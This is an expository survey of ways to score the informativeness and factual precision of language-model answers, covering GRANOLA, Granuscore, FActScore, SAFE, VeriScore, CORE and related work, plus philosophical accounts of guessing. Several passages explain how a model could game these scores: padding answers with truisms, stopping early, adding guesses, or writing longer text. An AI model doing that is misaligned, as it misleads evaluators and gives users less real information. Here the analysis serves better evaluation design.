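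Many questions don't ask for dates or places, so their answers have no obvious interval or area to measure. If someone asks who wrote a novel, for example, "a Scottish novelist" is clearly less specific than the author's name, but it's not obvious how to measure the difference. An evaluator can instead prepare a list of correct answers ordered from most to least specific. *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) introduced a method of this kind called GRANOLA, short for "granularity of labels".

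Their program compares the model's answer with each rung of the ladder and finds the most specific one that matches. An answer counts as accurate if it matches any rung. If it matches rung i, its informativeness is

exp(−λ(i − 1))

and if it matches none, its informativeness is 0. The top rung always scores 1, and the evaluator chooses λ, which sets how quickly the scores fall. The ladder for the birthplace of the actress Fiona Lewis has three rungs.

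| Rung | Answer | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Westcliff-on-Sea | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Essex | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| 3 | England | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0.14 |

The method doesn't determine the right value of λ, but whether a model should guess can depend on that value. Suppose a ladder for Einstein's birth has the day, year and century as its rungs, and a model gives them credences of 0.60, 0.95 and 0.999, as in the earlier example. The year has the highest expected informativeness if λ is 0.3, but the day does if λ is 0.6.

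The score depends on how many rungs an answer sits below the top of the ladder, not on how much less information it gives. If the question is where the sculptor Marcel Gaumont died, the ladder is "Paris", "Île-de-France" and "France". With λ at 0.5, "France" scores 0.37. Without "Île-de-France" on the ladder, it would score 0.61, although a reader would learn just as much from it. This makes scores hard to compare across questions, whereas the interval and the entity count at least use a common unit.

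The number of rungs also depends partly on how the ladders were made. Yona and colleagues started with EntityQuestions, an existing set of simple questions about people, places and works, each with a single accepted answer. They looked up short Wikidata descriptions of the entities in each question and answer, gave these to Google's PaLM 2-L, and asked it to write increasingly general answers, stopping before they became trivial. The result, GRANOLA-EQ, has 12,452 questions with an average of 2.9 answers each. In the Gaumont example, the Wikidata description of Paris did not mention Île-de-France, and the model added that rung from its own knowledge.

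About 30% of names matched several Wikidata entries. "Berlin", for example, matches the German capital and towns in Ohio, Massachusetts and Maryland. The program chose the entry with the lowest identification number, which is often the best known, but this sometimes picked the wrong one. To catch these errors, Yona and colleagues had a language model check whether each description fitted the question, and they removed 1,409 questions that failed.

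They then checked 124 of the remaining questions by hand. Every answer was correct, but 6% of the questions had a trivial answer on the ladder, such as "a music label" for the question of which music label represented a singer, and 9% had rungs in the wrong order, such as "a public university" above "a public university in Utah".

The trivial answers are a weakness for anyone worried about strategic vagueness, because the exponential never reaches zero and every rung therefore earns some credit. "A music label" would earn 0.61 with λ at 0.5, but it adds nothing to what the question already implied. Yona and colleagues also point out that general answers are easier to guess. A model could answer "Russia" for anyone with a Russian-sounding name and often be right without any information about the person.

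Matching answers to rungs adds further noise. The program measures how many words they share, so "London" can match "London Borough of Sutton" and receive credit for a more specific answer. BLEURT, a common alternative trained to measure similarity in meaning, does worse because it barely distinguishes correct but general answers from wrong ones. Its average score was 0.83 for answers that matched the original reference answer, 0.28 for those that matched only a lower rung, and 0.26 for wrong answers.

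### Scoring the wording alone

These methods all need a database entry or a prepared answer. *Granuscore* (Ellinger, Fichtl and colleagues, 2026) scores text without either, using a model trained to estimate how fine-grained a phrase is.

Granuscore starts from an embedding, a list of numbers that places a phrase at a point in an abstract space. The embedding comes from a model that other researchers trained on WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to specific, so that general terms lie near the centre of the space and specific ones lie further out. A second model, trained on the GRANOLA ladders, combines the phrase's distance from the centre with its similarity to 999 fixed reference entities to produce a single number. Granuscore then converts that number to a percentile among WordNet's nouns, giving a score from 0 to 100, with lower scores for more specific phrases.

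Granuscore scores a sentence by averaging the scores of its noun phrases. "Tony Hawk was born in San Diego" scores 29, "Tony Hawk was born in the United States" scores 55, and "A sportsman was born in the United States" scores 82.

The main test was to order pairs of GRANOLA answers by how specific they are. Some pairs came from the same ladder, like "San Diego" and "California". Others came from anywhere in the data, so the test could involve deciding whether "skateboarder" is more specific than "California".

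| Method | Same ladder | Any two answers |
|---|---|---|
| Granuscore | 89.0% | 83.8% |
| Distance from the centre only | 87.9% | 80.8% |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini | 81.6% | 76.8% |
| Word count | 51.5% | 50.5% |

GPT-4.1 mini scored each answer from 1 to 4 and often gave two rungs the same score, which the test counts as a mistake. On a statistic that ignores ties, it scored higher than Granuscore. It therefore seems good at spotting large differences in specificity but bad at separating neighbouring rungs.

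Evidence for longer texts is weaker. Ellinger and colleagues expected the introductions of scientific papers to be more general than the related work sections, and Granuscore's scores matched this expectation in 69% of papers. But they tried dozens of ways to combine scores across a passage and chose the one that did best on these same papers, so the figure is probably somewhat too high.

Since Granuscore uses only the text, it gives a phrase the same score whatever the question. In the GRANOLA data, "England" appears 487 times, at almost every level from the most specific answer on a ladder to the least, and Granuscore learns an average of these positions. Its score estimates only specificity, so an evaluator who wants to measure informativeness has to check separately whether the detail answers the question.

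The score is also computed without checking whether the answer is true. Ellinger and colleagues scored the answers that six language models gave to four sets of questions, with lower scores meaning finer detail. Wrong answers averaged 66.0, correct ones 69.6, and replies that did not attempt an answer 72.5. A reward for fine detail alone would therefore have favoured wrong answers. Wrong answers were more detailed partly because questions requiring finer answers were harder.

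### Whether people agree about specificity

A language model wrote the rungs used in these tests. To check whether automatic scores match human judgment, Ellinger and Groh showed two annotators 200 pairs of model answers and asked which answer in each pair was more fine-grained. The annotators could also label the two answers as equal or not comparable, or mark one as an abstention. They worked separately at first and chose the same label for 68% of the pairs.

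Some of that agreement would occur by chance. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this. A κ of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The annotators' κ was 0.55, which is usually considered moderate. Even people with clear instructions often disagree about which of two answers is more specific.

After discussing their disagreements, the annotators judged 21 of the 200 pairs not comparable. The logic of entailment would lead us to expect such pairs, since "a Scottish author" and "a novelist" each contain something that the other leaves out. Any method that gives every answer a single number still has to rank them.

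Ellinger and Groh then compared the final labels with several automatic measures. One was an LLM judge, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, which received the same instructions as the annotators. Its κ over all 200 pairs was 0.62. The annotators' κ of 0.55 compares their first impressions, while the judge's uses labels they had already discussed, so the higher value does not show that the judge is more reliable than a person. The other measures can only rank answers, so the fairest comparison uses the 162 pairs that the annotators could order.

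| Measure | Agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 75% | 0.57 |
| Granuscore and word count | 70% | 0.48 |
| Word count | 64% | 0.38 |
| Granuscore | 58% | 0.26 |

Counting words matched human judgment better than Granuscore did, but was no better than chance on the GRANOLA ladders. The ladders consist of short phrases, and a general description such as "an American playwright" can be longer than a name. In full sentences, extra words more often add detail.

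Longer answers can also contain a different kind of detail. Ellinger and colleagues distinguish granularity from *sentence specificity*, the amount of descriptive information in a sentence. "The skateboarder won the competition and set a new record" gives more information than "The skateboarder won the competition", but it refers to the skateboarder and the competition in equally general terms. People's ratings of sentence specificity correlate with length, from 0.45 for tweets to 0.68 for Yelp reviews of restaurants and businesses. The annotators in the study of answer pairs were told to ignore length, but Ellinger and Groh cannot tell whether they did, or whether the longer answers really were more fine-grained.

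This may not matter much for measuring a model after training, but the combined score would be risky as a reward. It gives word count 70% of the weight, so a model could raise its score just by writing more. The LLM judge is a better candidate, but it disagreed with the annotators on a quarter of the pairs, and a model trained on its verdicts could learn to exploit whatever causes those disagreements.

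### Why a model's own probabilities do not measure content

A language model already produces probabilities, which we could use instead of a separate measure. The model writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The *surprisal* of a token is the negative logarithm of its probability. Adding up the surprisals in an answer gives a number of bits that looks like Carnap and Bar-Hillel's inf.

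But this is the probability of a string of words, and inf requires the probability of a claim. "He was born in 1879" and "His birth occurred in the year 1879" make the same claim, but the second is a less common phrasing and will usually have a higher surprisal, so its unusual wording would count as extra information.

An early test of specificity shows that the two kinds of probability can even rank a specific and a general answer in opposite orders. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Can Language Models Be Specific?*, gave models sentences with a missing word, such as "Toronto is located in ...", and compared the probabilities the models assigned to a specific answer ("Ontario") and a general one ("Canada"). They built more than 20,000 such pairs from chains of facts in Wikidata. In a sample of 400 pairs, people agreed about 97% of the time on which answer was more specific.

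The five models, all versions of GPT-2, BERT and RoBERTa from 2018 and 2019, gave the specific word the higher probability in 57% to 63% of cases on average. Huang and colleagues wanted models to be specific and considered this preference too weak. The result is a bigger problem for using surprisal to measure content, because the specific word should always have the higher surprisal but did in only about 40% of cases, which is less than chance.

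This is consistent with the rule that a weaker claim is at least as probable as a stronger one. Both claims about Toronto are true, but only one word can fill the gap, so the probability is split between "Ontario" and "Canada", among other words. A model trained on text where "Toronto, Ontario" is common may give "Ontario" a higher probability for that reason alone.

Word frequency in ordinary text is no better as a general guide. Huang and colleagues tried always treating the rarer word as the more specific one. This worked for 95% of locations and 86% of birthplaces, since towns are mentioned less often than countries. It was right only about half the time for occupations, categories and parts of things, where a more specific word such as "singer" is not reliably rarer than a general one such as "musician".

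Surprisal also rises when the model is unsure, so a reward based on it would be higher for a guessed date than for one the model knows.

Researchers mostly use token probabilities to estimate how confident a model is, rather than how specific its answer is. Ellinger and Groh use them to test whether a model gives less specific answers when it is less sure. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* tested several confidence measures based on token probabilities on biographies written by one of OpenAI's open models. The best measure rated a correct claim above an incorrect one 69% of the time, compared with 74% for the model's own stated confidence.

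*Semantic entropy* measures how much answers vary in meaning, ignoring differences in wording. An evaluator samples several answers to the same question, groups those that mean the same thing, and calculates the entropy of the groups. The entropy is zero if every answer has the same meaning and high if the answers are spread over many meanings.

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers vary, and it also doesn't measure how much each answer rules out. A model that replies "14 March 1879" twenty times has the same semantic entropy, zero, as one that replies "some time in the past" twenty times. Low entropy doesn't guarantee that an answer is true either. When Ellinger and Groh asked Google's Gemma 4 31B twenty times where the Kenyan president Jomo Kenyatta died, it answered Nairobi every time, but he died in Mombasa.

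## Counting claims in long answers without paying for filler

Correct answers to an open-ended request such as "Tell me about Einstein" can't be ranked on a single ladder. Most researchers instead use software to split the reply into *atomic claims*, short standalone statements that each carry one piece of information, and then check each claim against a source. The share of claims that the evidence supports is the reply's *factual precision*, which a model can raise by writing a shorter reply or by padding it.

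### Splitting an answer and checking its claims

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, introduced the best-known measure of this kind. They checked claims instead of whole sentences because sentences often mix truth and error. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 claims on average, and 40% of the sentences combined supported and unsupported claims. For a reply y, the measure is

f(y) = (supported claims in y) / (all claims in y)

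and a model's FActScore is the average of f over the prompts it answers. Refusals do not count, and every claim has the same weight.

Min and colleagues asked three systems for biographies of 183 people and checked them against Wikipedia. Human annotators corrected a draft list of claims and labelled each claim as supported, unsupported or irrelevant. OpenAI's InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and Perplexity AI, which searches the web, 71.5%. Because human checking cost $4 per biography, Min and colleagues also automated it. One language model splits the text into claims, and another judges each claim using relevant Wikipedia passages. For each of the three systems, the best automatic version came within 2 points of the human score.

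Automatic scores are better for ranking models than for measuring how accurate any one model is. Lage and Ostermann (*OpenFActScore*, 2025) rebuilt the FActScore software with freely available models and scored the biographies that ten models had written for the original study. The ranking stayed the same, but GPT-4's score fell from 73.1% to 50.1%.

An answer can also score high despite large omissions. Min and colleagues give the example of a short, accurate biography of Mary I of England that explains how she lost her place in the line of succession but not how she regained it. In all three systems, claims near the end of a biography were less accurate than earlier ones, so a model could raise its score by stopping early.

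Among 2023 models, FActScore ranks Alpaca 65B above Vicuna 13B, but a reader who can check doubtful claims might prefer Vicuna. Alpaca scored 55.6% with 17 claims per biography, or about 10 supported and 8 unsupported. Vicuna scored 46.6% with 51 claims, or about 24 supported and 27 unsupported.

The software that Min (2023) released lowers the scores of very short answers, although the paper's definition of the score doesn't include this penalty. If an answer has n claims, with n no greater than 10, the program multiplies its precision by exp(1 − 10/n). An answer with ten claims loses nothing, one with five keeps 37% of its score, and one with two keeps 2%. But ten claims are only about two sentences, and truisms count towards the ten. A model with five true claims can therefore avoid the penalty by adding five truisms.

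### Rewarding the number of supported claims

In 2024, Wei and colleagues introduced a stronger remedy for brevity, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE). According to *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025), SAFE splits an answer into claims, rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone, discards irrelevant ones, and checks the rest with Google Search. It then combines precision with a rough measure of completeness. Suppose an answer has T claims, the evidence supports S of them, and a full answer is expected to have K supported claims.

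- Precision is P = S/T.
- Recall is R = min(1, S/K).
- F1@K = 2PR/(P + R), or 0 if S is 0.

F1@K is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low. With K set to 20, four answers would score as follows.

| Answer | Precision | Recall | F1@20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 claims, all supported | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 20 claims, 16 supported | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 40 claims, 20 supported | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
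| The first answer plus 15 truisms | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The five-claim answer has perfect precision but the lowest score, so a model no longer gains by saying less. It can now gain by padding, because adding fifteen truisms to that answer gives it a perfect score without telling the reader anything new.

F1@K can also encourage guessing. When S is at most K, the formula simplifies to 2S/(T + K). A model with fewer than K supported claims therefore raises its expected score by adding any claim whose credence exceeds S/(T + K), half its current score. For the five-claim answer, that threshold is only 0.20. Adding 15 guesses that each have a 25% chance of being right raises its expected score from 0.40 to 0.44, even though about 11 of them will be wrong. Once the answer has K supported claims, another claim helps only if its credence exceeds roughly the answer's current precision.

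The score also depends heavily on K. In *VERISCORE*, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) set K to the median number of claims across all the tested models' answers to each type of prompt. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which uses the same measure with GPT-5 as the checker, uses the median number of supported claims instead. Either way, K falls if all the tested models make fewer claims. With a K of 10, the five-claim answer would score 0.67 instead of 0.40. In *Beyond Precision*, Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026) object that the right number of facts depends on the question and on how much detail the person wants, and that it cannot be inferred from the models' own behaviour.

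### Counting only claims that someone could verify

Software that counts claims first needs a definition of a claim. Song and colleagues found that SAFE's extraction method turned almost everything in a text into a claim, including "I am 1000% better" and "3.2 is a number". It could also count a single statement several times. It split one description of Longwood House, where Napoleon lived in exile, into four overlapping claims: that it is a place, a Napoleonic museum, one of the best such museums, and one of the best in the world.

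VeriScore keeps F1@K but extracts only *verifiable claims*, each of which describes a single event or state with the details of time and place needed to identify it. The extractor uses neighbouring sentences to resolve references such as "he", and it skips advice, opinions and fiction. GPT-4's answers contained 2.3 verifiable claims per sentence when it continued passages from non-fiction books, but only 0.03 when it wrote stories.

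Three annotators compared claims extracted by VeriScore and SAFE and preferred VeriScore's in 93% of 360 judgments. Song and colleagues left out SAFE's relevance check to save time and money, so the comparison may understate how well the full SAFE system works. They also report that the check sometimes removes claims worth verifying.

VeriScore removes some filler, but a verifiable claim can still be trivial. "Adil Rami is a footballer" describes a state, and a search will confirm it, but it adds little to a biography of a famous footballer.

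VeriScore's verification step counts a claim as unsupported when search results neither support nor contradict it, so a specific, true claim that few web pages mention can lower a model's score just as a false one does. When annotators checked 320 claims against search results, the results supported 55%, contradicted about 3% and left 42% undecided.

### Removing filler with CORE

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, showed how easily a model can exploit factual precision. They asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to state something "tautological, obviously true and easily verifiable" about Adil Rami and repeat it in different words. It replied that he was a professional football player, part of a football squad and a player in a football league. They found that models trained to write obvious or repetitive text can score above 80% while telling the reader almost nothing.

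CORE is a filter that works between the splitting and checking steps. It first gives each claim a weight that reflects how informative it is. To do this, it uses a list of *bleached claims*, which are likely to be true of any subject of the relevant type. The list for biographies includes "is a person", "breathes", "exists" and "has some abilities". If H is this list and c is a claim in the answer, the weight is

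w(c) = −log P(c given H)

This weight is the relative information that Carnap and Bar-Hillel defined, where the bleached claims represent what the listener already knows. A claim that is almost certainly true of anyone who exists and breathes has a weight near zero.

The probability comes from a language model trained to estimate how likely one sentence is if another is true. In practice, CORE compares c with each bleached claim separately and uses the lowest weight. It discards c if a second model finds that any bleached claim entails c.

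CORE then selects claims that do not overlap. Let xᵢ be 1 if CORE keeps claim i and 0 if it does not. The program solves an integer programming problem, which means finding the best combination of whole-number choices under fixed constraints:

maximise w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

subject to xᵢ + xⱼ ≤ 1 whenever claim i entails claim j or claim j entails claim i.

Under this constraint, CORE can keep only one of two claims if either entails the other. Another constraint requires a minimum share of the selected claims to follow from the sentences they came from, which guards against mistakes in splitting sentences into claims. The score is the share of selected claims that the checker finds supported.

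Suppose a biography says its subject was a person born in London, England, but the subject was born in Leeds. Splitting might produce three claims: that the subject was a person, was born in England and was born in London. The first two are true, so ordinary factual precision is 67%. CORE discards the first claim because it is bleached. "Born in London" entails "born in England" and has a larger weight, so CORE keeps only "born in London", which is false, and the score falls to 0.

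This lowers the score for overconfident detail, because the model no longer gets credit for a safe claim contained in a wrong specific one. The drawback is that the reader learned the correct country, and the score doesn't count that.

The weights also penalize a model for listing every alternative. If an answer says that a coin landed heads and that it landed tails, one of the two claims must be true, so ordinary precision can be 50%. If splitting the answer also produces the combined claim that the coin landed both heads and tails, CORE gives that claim an enormous weight because it is almost impossible. CORE then keeps only the combined claim, which is false, so the score is 0. Carnap and Bar-Hillel's result that a contradiction has infinite content is useful here because the checker also tests whether the claim is true.

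### How well CORE works

To test CORE, Jiang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct and the much older GPT-2 to write bad biographies. They wrote examples for five people, used Mistral to generate similar texts about others, and trained both models on the results. One version of each model wrote uninformative text, such as "Toyoko Tokiwa has weight". The other repeated an easy fact in many ways. The table gives factual precision for Mistral's ordinary answers and for both kinds of bad answer.

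| Subject and base measure | CORE | Ordinary | Uninformative | Repetitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, FActScore | No | 54.0% | 83.0% | 78.0% |
| | Yes | 49.6% | 36.2% | 21.9% |
| Biographies, SAFE | No | 61.7% | 84.8% | 80.6% |
| | Yes | 61.3% | 29.6% | 14.5% |
| Geography, FActScore | No | 79.9% | 86.7% | 84.9% |
| | Yes | 78.3% | 53.7% | 32.7% |
| Medicine, SAFE | No | 83.4% | 83.6% | 87.3% |
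| | Yes | 71.3% | 4.2% | 1.8% |

Both kinds of bad answer outscored the ordinary ones in every row without CORE, but the ordinary answers always scored higher once CORE was applied. GPT-2's uninformative biographies scored 82.2% on FActScore, well above Mistral's ordinary ones, but only 0.7% after CORE filtered them.

In a second test, Jiang and colleagues used filler to hide errors. They took ordinary biographies, made about half of the supported claims false, and added sentences from the models trained to write badly. With fewer than ten added sentences, the corrupted biographies scored higher than the originals on plain FActScore. With CORE, their scores stayed fairly stable and never exceeded those of the originals.

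CORE does not penalise brevity, because an answer with one informative, true claim still scores 100%. A developer could combine CORE with F1@K by counting only the claims that CORE keeps. The five-claim answer with 15 truisms would then score 0.40 again instead of 1.0, if CORE removed all 15. Jiang and colleagues tested CORE only on precision. K would also need to be recalculated after filtering, because the filter removes claims from good answers too.

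### Where filler still gets through

Even in these tests, CORE left some filler in. Uninformative answers about geography still scored 53.7%, so a model rewarded for this score would get substantial credit for saying almost nothing.

One cause is the quality of the models that judge entailment and probability. The repetitive training examples describe the actress Kalki Koechlin as an Indian citizen, of Indian descent and hailing from India. These claims add little to one another, but none strictly entails the others, so even an accurate entailment model could let CORE keep all three. Jiang and colleagues found that three entailment models produced almost identical scores, with correlations of 0.98 or more, but they tested the models on ordinary biographies, which contain less filler for the models to disagree about.

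The results also depend on the list of bleached claims. Users can write the list by hand or have a language model generate it, and either method may leave out truisms that a model later produces. A list can also be too broad. The one for biographies includes "is famous" and "is a star", which are false of most people and could be informative about some. The same list also doesn't suit every listener. Someone who asks about "the footballer Adil Rami" learns nothing from "Adil Rami is a footballer", but the claim is informative to someone who knows only the name.

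Relevance needs a separate test because a claim can be surprising without answering the question. The capacity of a stadium where Rami once played is hard to guess from the fact that Rami exists, so a claim stating it gets a high weight. Jiang and colleagues therefore optionally multiply the weight by 1 if a language model judges the original sentence relevant and by 0 otherwise. Irrelevant claims are common enough to affect results. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) found that removing them lowered precision by 4 to 15 percentage points. A strict filter can also discard useful claims, as SAFE's relevance check showed.

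### Checking whether the important facts are there

An evaluator can measure omissions directly by listing the facts that a good answer should contain and calculating *recall*, the share of those facts that the answer covers. *LongRecall* (2025) explains why matching the facts to the answer's claims is difficult. Several claims may cover a fact only when taken together, and an answer with 20 claims has more than a million possible combinations of claims.

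Jafari and colleagues build the list automatically. Their program retrieves documents about the question, asks a language model to extract specific facts from them, and merges duplicates. Another prompt rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance, meaning how directly it helps to answer the question, and for salience, meaning how central it is to the topic. The program rescales the ratings to run from 0 to 1 and adds them to get the fact's importance. Weighted recall is

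(total importance of the facts covered) / (total importance of all reference facts)

A fact rated 5 on both scales has an importance of 2, a fact rated 3 on both has 1, and a fact rated 1 on both has 0. If these are the only three reference facts, an answer that covers just one of them has an ordinary recall of 33%, but its weighted recall is 67% if it covers the first fact and 0% if it covers the third.

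Truisms do not help a model here unless they appear on the list of reference facts. Suppose the list has 20 equally important facts and the five-claim answer covers five of them. Its recall is 0.25, and adding 15 unlisted truisms does not change that. Precision cannot exceed 1, so the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, cannot exceed 0.40 however many such truisms the model adds.

Jafari and colleagues tested six models on three sets of prompts. The results for two of the models on LongFact, a set of questions about many subjects, show the downside of longer answers.

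| Model | Claims per reference fact | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 5.2 | 38.6% | 42.6% | 36.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8.1 | 28.6% | 44.4% | 30.4% |

Gemini made over 50% more claims but gained less than 2 points of recall, and its precision was 10 points lower. Across the three sets of prompts, the models covered the few most important facts more reliably than the whole list.

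The absolute scores need more caution. On biographies of the same 183 people that Min and colleagues used, no model had a precision above 14.1% or a recall above 10.9%. GPT-4o mini scored 13.3% for precision, whereas the older ChatGPT had scored 58.3% when people checked its claims against Wikipedia. The newer model is unlikely to have been so much less accurate. More likely, the retrieved documents did not cover most of what it said. Jafari and colleagues acknowledge that missing or conflicting evidence can distort the reference list too.

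Other researchers define completeness or importance differently. Jafari and colleagues describe ICAT, which measures how many subtopics of a question an answer covers, and VeriFact, which checks for missing facts using the prompt and the answer. They also describe a 2025 method by Wanner and colleagues that weights claims by importance when calculating precision, so an error about a central point lowers the score more than one about a side issue.

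### When the evidence is missing or conflicting

Most of these measures give each claim a yes-or-no verdict. *FACTREASONER* (Marinescu, Bhattacharjya and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method that instead calculates the probability that a claim is true given all the evidence retrieved. The method starts by assigning each claim a probability of 0.5 and each retrieved passage a high probability, such as 0.99. A language model estimates how strongly each passage supports or contradicts each claim, and the method combines these estimates.

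In one example, a passage supports a claim with probability 0.8 and another contradicts it with probability 0.9. The claim's resulting probability is 0.32, so FactReasoner counts it as unsupported. Adding a third passage that contradicts the second weakens the evidence against the claim. The claim's probability rises to 0.59, so FactReasoner counts it as supported.

Marinescu and colleagues tested this on 157 ChatGPT biographies that people had already checked, using Llama 3.1 70B as the judge. The true average precision was 62%. FactReasoner estimated 60%, FActScore's prompt 59% and VeriScore's prompt 38%. FactReasoner's estimates for individual biographies were off by an average of 11 percentage points, compared with 16 for FActScore's prompt and 27 for VeriScore's. FActScore's average was close to the truth partly because its overestimates and underestimates cancelled out.

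The improvement requires much more computation. For a biography with 31 claims and three passages retrieved for each, FactReasoner may need almost 2,900 comparisons, whereas the simpler methods need about 31. On answers that nobody had checked by hand, its scores were similar to those of the other methods, so whether it has an advantage there is unknown.

Marinescu and colleagues also propose a score that averages −P log P over an answer's claims, where P is each claim's probability, and they treat values near 0 as a sign of truthfulness. But −P log P approaches 0 both when a claim is almost certainly true and when it is almost certainly false. A model could therefore get a nearly perfect score by stating obvious falsehoods, which makes the score unsuitable as a reward.

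Better reasoning about evidence does not remove filler, since "Einstein existed" would get a probability close to 1. It also cannot supply evidence that the search did not find. FactReasoner estimated the precision of the same answers to history questions at 45% with Wikipedia passages and 76% with Google results. Training a model on such a score would reward widely repeated facts over equally true ones that are harder to find.

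## Scoring information and error together

A more detailed answer scores higher on information but risks scoring lower on truth, so a score that combines the two must specify how much information makes up for how much risk of being wrong. Philosophers worked on this problem long before language models existed, when they asked what someone should conclude from inconclusive evidence.

### Levi's degree of boldness

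In his 1967 book *Gambling with Truth*, the philosopher Isaac Levi treated accepting a conclusion as a decision under risk. *The value of truth and the value of information* (2006) describes truth and information as the two things at stake in his theory.

Olsson (2006), in *Potential Answers*, sets out the formula. Let P(A) be a person's credence in answer A, and let M(A) be the weight of the possibilities that A leaves open, much like Carnap and Bar-Hillel's logical probability. The informational value of A is then 1 − M(A), which is their cont. The expected value of accepting A is

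αP(A) + (1 − α)(1 − M(A))

where α is the weight on truth. Dividing by α and subtracting a constant gives a simpler score that ranks answers in the same order:

P(A) − qM(A), where q = (1 − α)/α

Levi interprets q as the person's degree of boldness. In Olsson's example, someone predicts the colour of a liquid after a chemical reaction and has credences of 0.90 for red, 0.09 for white and 0.01 for blue. Each colour has an M of 1/3.

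| Answer | Credence | Score, q = 0.2 | Score, q = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Red or white | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Red, white or blue | 1 | 0.80 | 0.70 |

Adding a colour to the answer gains that colour's credence and loses q/3. White has a credence of 0.09, so adding it is worthwhile only if q is below 0.27. The bolder person, whose q is above this, says "red", and the more cautious one, whose q is below it, says "red or white".

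A contradiction, which had the highest content in Carnap and Bar-Hillel's theory, scores 0 under this formula because its credence and M are both 0. Declining to go beyond the evidence scores 1 − q, so a contradiction never scores higher than declining as long as q is no greater than 1.

But Levi's formula still gives false answers credit for being informative. The second term in the first formula is the same whether A is true or false, so a specific false answer scores higher than a vague false one, which is awkward for a score meant to discourage invented detail.

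### Why "Yale or Harvard" is a good guess

*Good Guesses* (Dorst and Mandelkern, 2021) removes this feature by giving every false answer the same value. Its main example is Latif, who is choosing between four law schools. Of past applicants with the same choice, 38% went to Yale, 30% to Harvard, 20% to Stanford and 12% to NYU.

If someone asks where Latif will go to university, "Yale" and "Yale or Harvard" are both natural guesses, but "Yale, Stanford or NYU" is a strange one. Probability alone can't explain the difference, because "Yale, Stanford or NYU" has a 70% chance of being true and "Yale or Harvard" has only 68%.

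Dorst and Mandelkern treat the question as a partition, with one cell for each school. If S is the share of cells that a guess rules out, a true guess is worth J^S and a false one is worth 0. J is a number of at least 1 that represents how much the guesser values information. The expected value of a guess is therefore

P × J^S

| Guess | Probability | Ruled out | Value at J = 5 | Best when J is |
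|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yale | 38% | 3 of 4 | 1.27 | above 10.25 |
| Yale or Harvard | 68% | 2 of 4 | 1.52 | 2.80 to 10.25 |
| Yale, Harvard or Stanford | 88% | 1 of 4 | 1.32 | 1.67 to 2.80 |
| Yale, Stanford or NYU | 70% | 1 of 4 | 1.05 | never |
| One of the four | 100% | 0 of 4 | 1.00 | below 1.67 |

"Yale or Harvard" beats "Yale, Stanford or NYU" whenever J is above 1.12, because ruling out another school is worth more than 2 percentage points of probability. Someone with a lower J still has no reason to choose "Yale, Stanford or NYU", because replacing NYU with Harvard raises the probability to 88% and rules out just as many schools.

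Irrelevant detail can't help either. "Yale, and it's cold in London today" rules out the same three schools as "Yale" and is less likely to be true.

By contrast, Levi's formula never ranks "Yale" alone highest. Each school in the answer lowers the score by q/4, which is at most 0.25, so adding Harvard, at 30%, always raises the total. Dorst and Mandelkern object that the formula can also rank a contradiction above an answer that could be true. If the question is only whether Latif will go to Yale, "yes" scores 0.38 − q/2, which is negative when q is above 0.76, while "he will and he won't" scores 0.

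Their own theory penalizes error only implicitly. Guessing "one of the four" is certain to earn 1 point, and a more specific guess risks that point. The closer J is to 1, the less there is to gain by taking the risk.

With a high enough J, the best guess can be one that is probably false, such as "Yale" at 38%. Choosing such a guess is reasonable when people are guessing, since they often signal how sure they are by saying "I'd guess Yale" or "definitely Yale". It would be a bad rule for a language model that states its guesses as plain facts.

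### When irrelevant alternatives change the best guess

In *Good Guesses as Accuracy-Specificity Tradeoffs*, Skipper accepts the basic idea but argues that Dorst and Mandelkern measure specificity wrongly. Suppose that Tiger Woods has a 98% chance of winning a golf tournament, Phil Mickelson has a 1% chance, and the other players share the remaining 1%. "Woods" seems a better guess than "Woods or Mickelson" because it is much more specific and almost as likely to be true.

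Under P × J^S, which answer scores higher depends on the number of players. With three players, "Woods" scores higher if J is above 1.03. With J at 5, "Woods or Mickelson" scores higher once there are 159 players, because ruling out Mickelson as well then adds less than 1% to the share of players ruled out. For any value of J, "Woods or Mickelson" scores higher if the field is large enough.

A related problem arises when all the possibilities are equally likely. At a J of 4, someone guessing a coin toss is indifferent between "heads" and "heads or tails", but the same person guessing a die roll should name four of the six faces. Skipper thinks there should be a neutral attitude to risk under which all guesses are equally good in both cases.

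Skipper's repair replaces the share of cells ruled out with a logarithm. If the question has n cells and the guess leaves c of them open, its specificity is log(n/c). Using natural logarithms, the expected value becomes

P × J^log(n/c) = P × (n/c)^log J

When someone compares two guesses about the same question, n cancels out, so the number of other golfers no longer matters. At J = e, about 2.72, the value is P × n/c. This is the expected payout of a one-dollar bet at odds that would be fair if every cell were equally likely, so all guesses about a coin or a die are worth 1. "Yale or Harvard" is still the best guess about Latif for J between about 1.89 and 2.32.

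The repair has a drawback. Suppose three horses have winning chances of 50%, 26% and 24%. Dorst and Mandelkern hold that a reasonable person may name one, two or all three, depending on how much they value information. Under Skipper's formula, no value of J makes it best to name exactly two. Skipper thinks this is acceptable, because it is odd to name the second horse but not the third when their chances are almost equal.

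Skipper's golf example is the more serious problem for benchmark designers. If a score depended on the share of alternatives an answer rules out, an evaluator could change which answer scores best by adding implausible wrong answers to the list.
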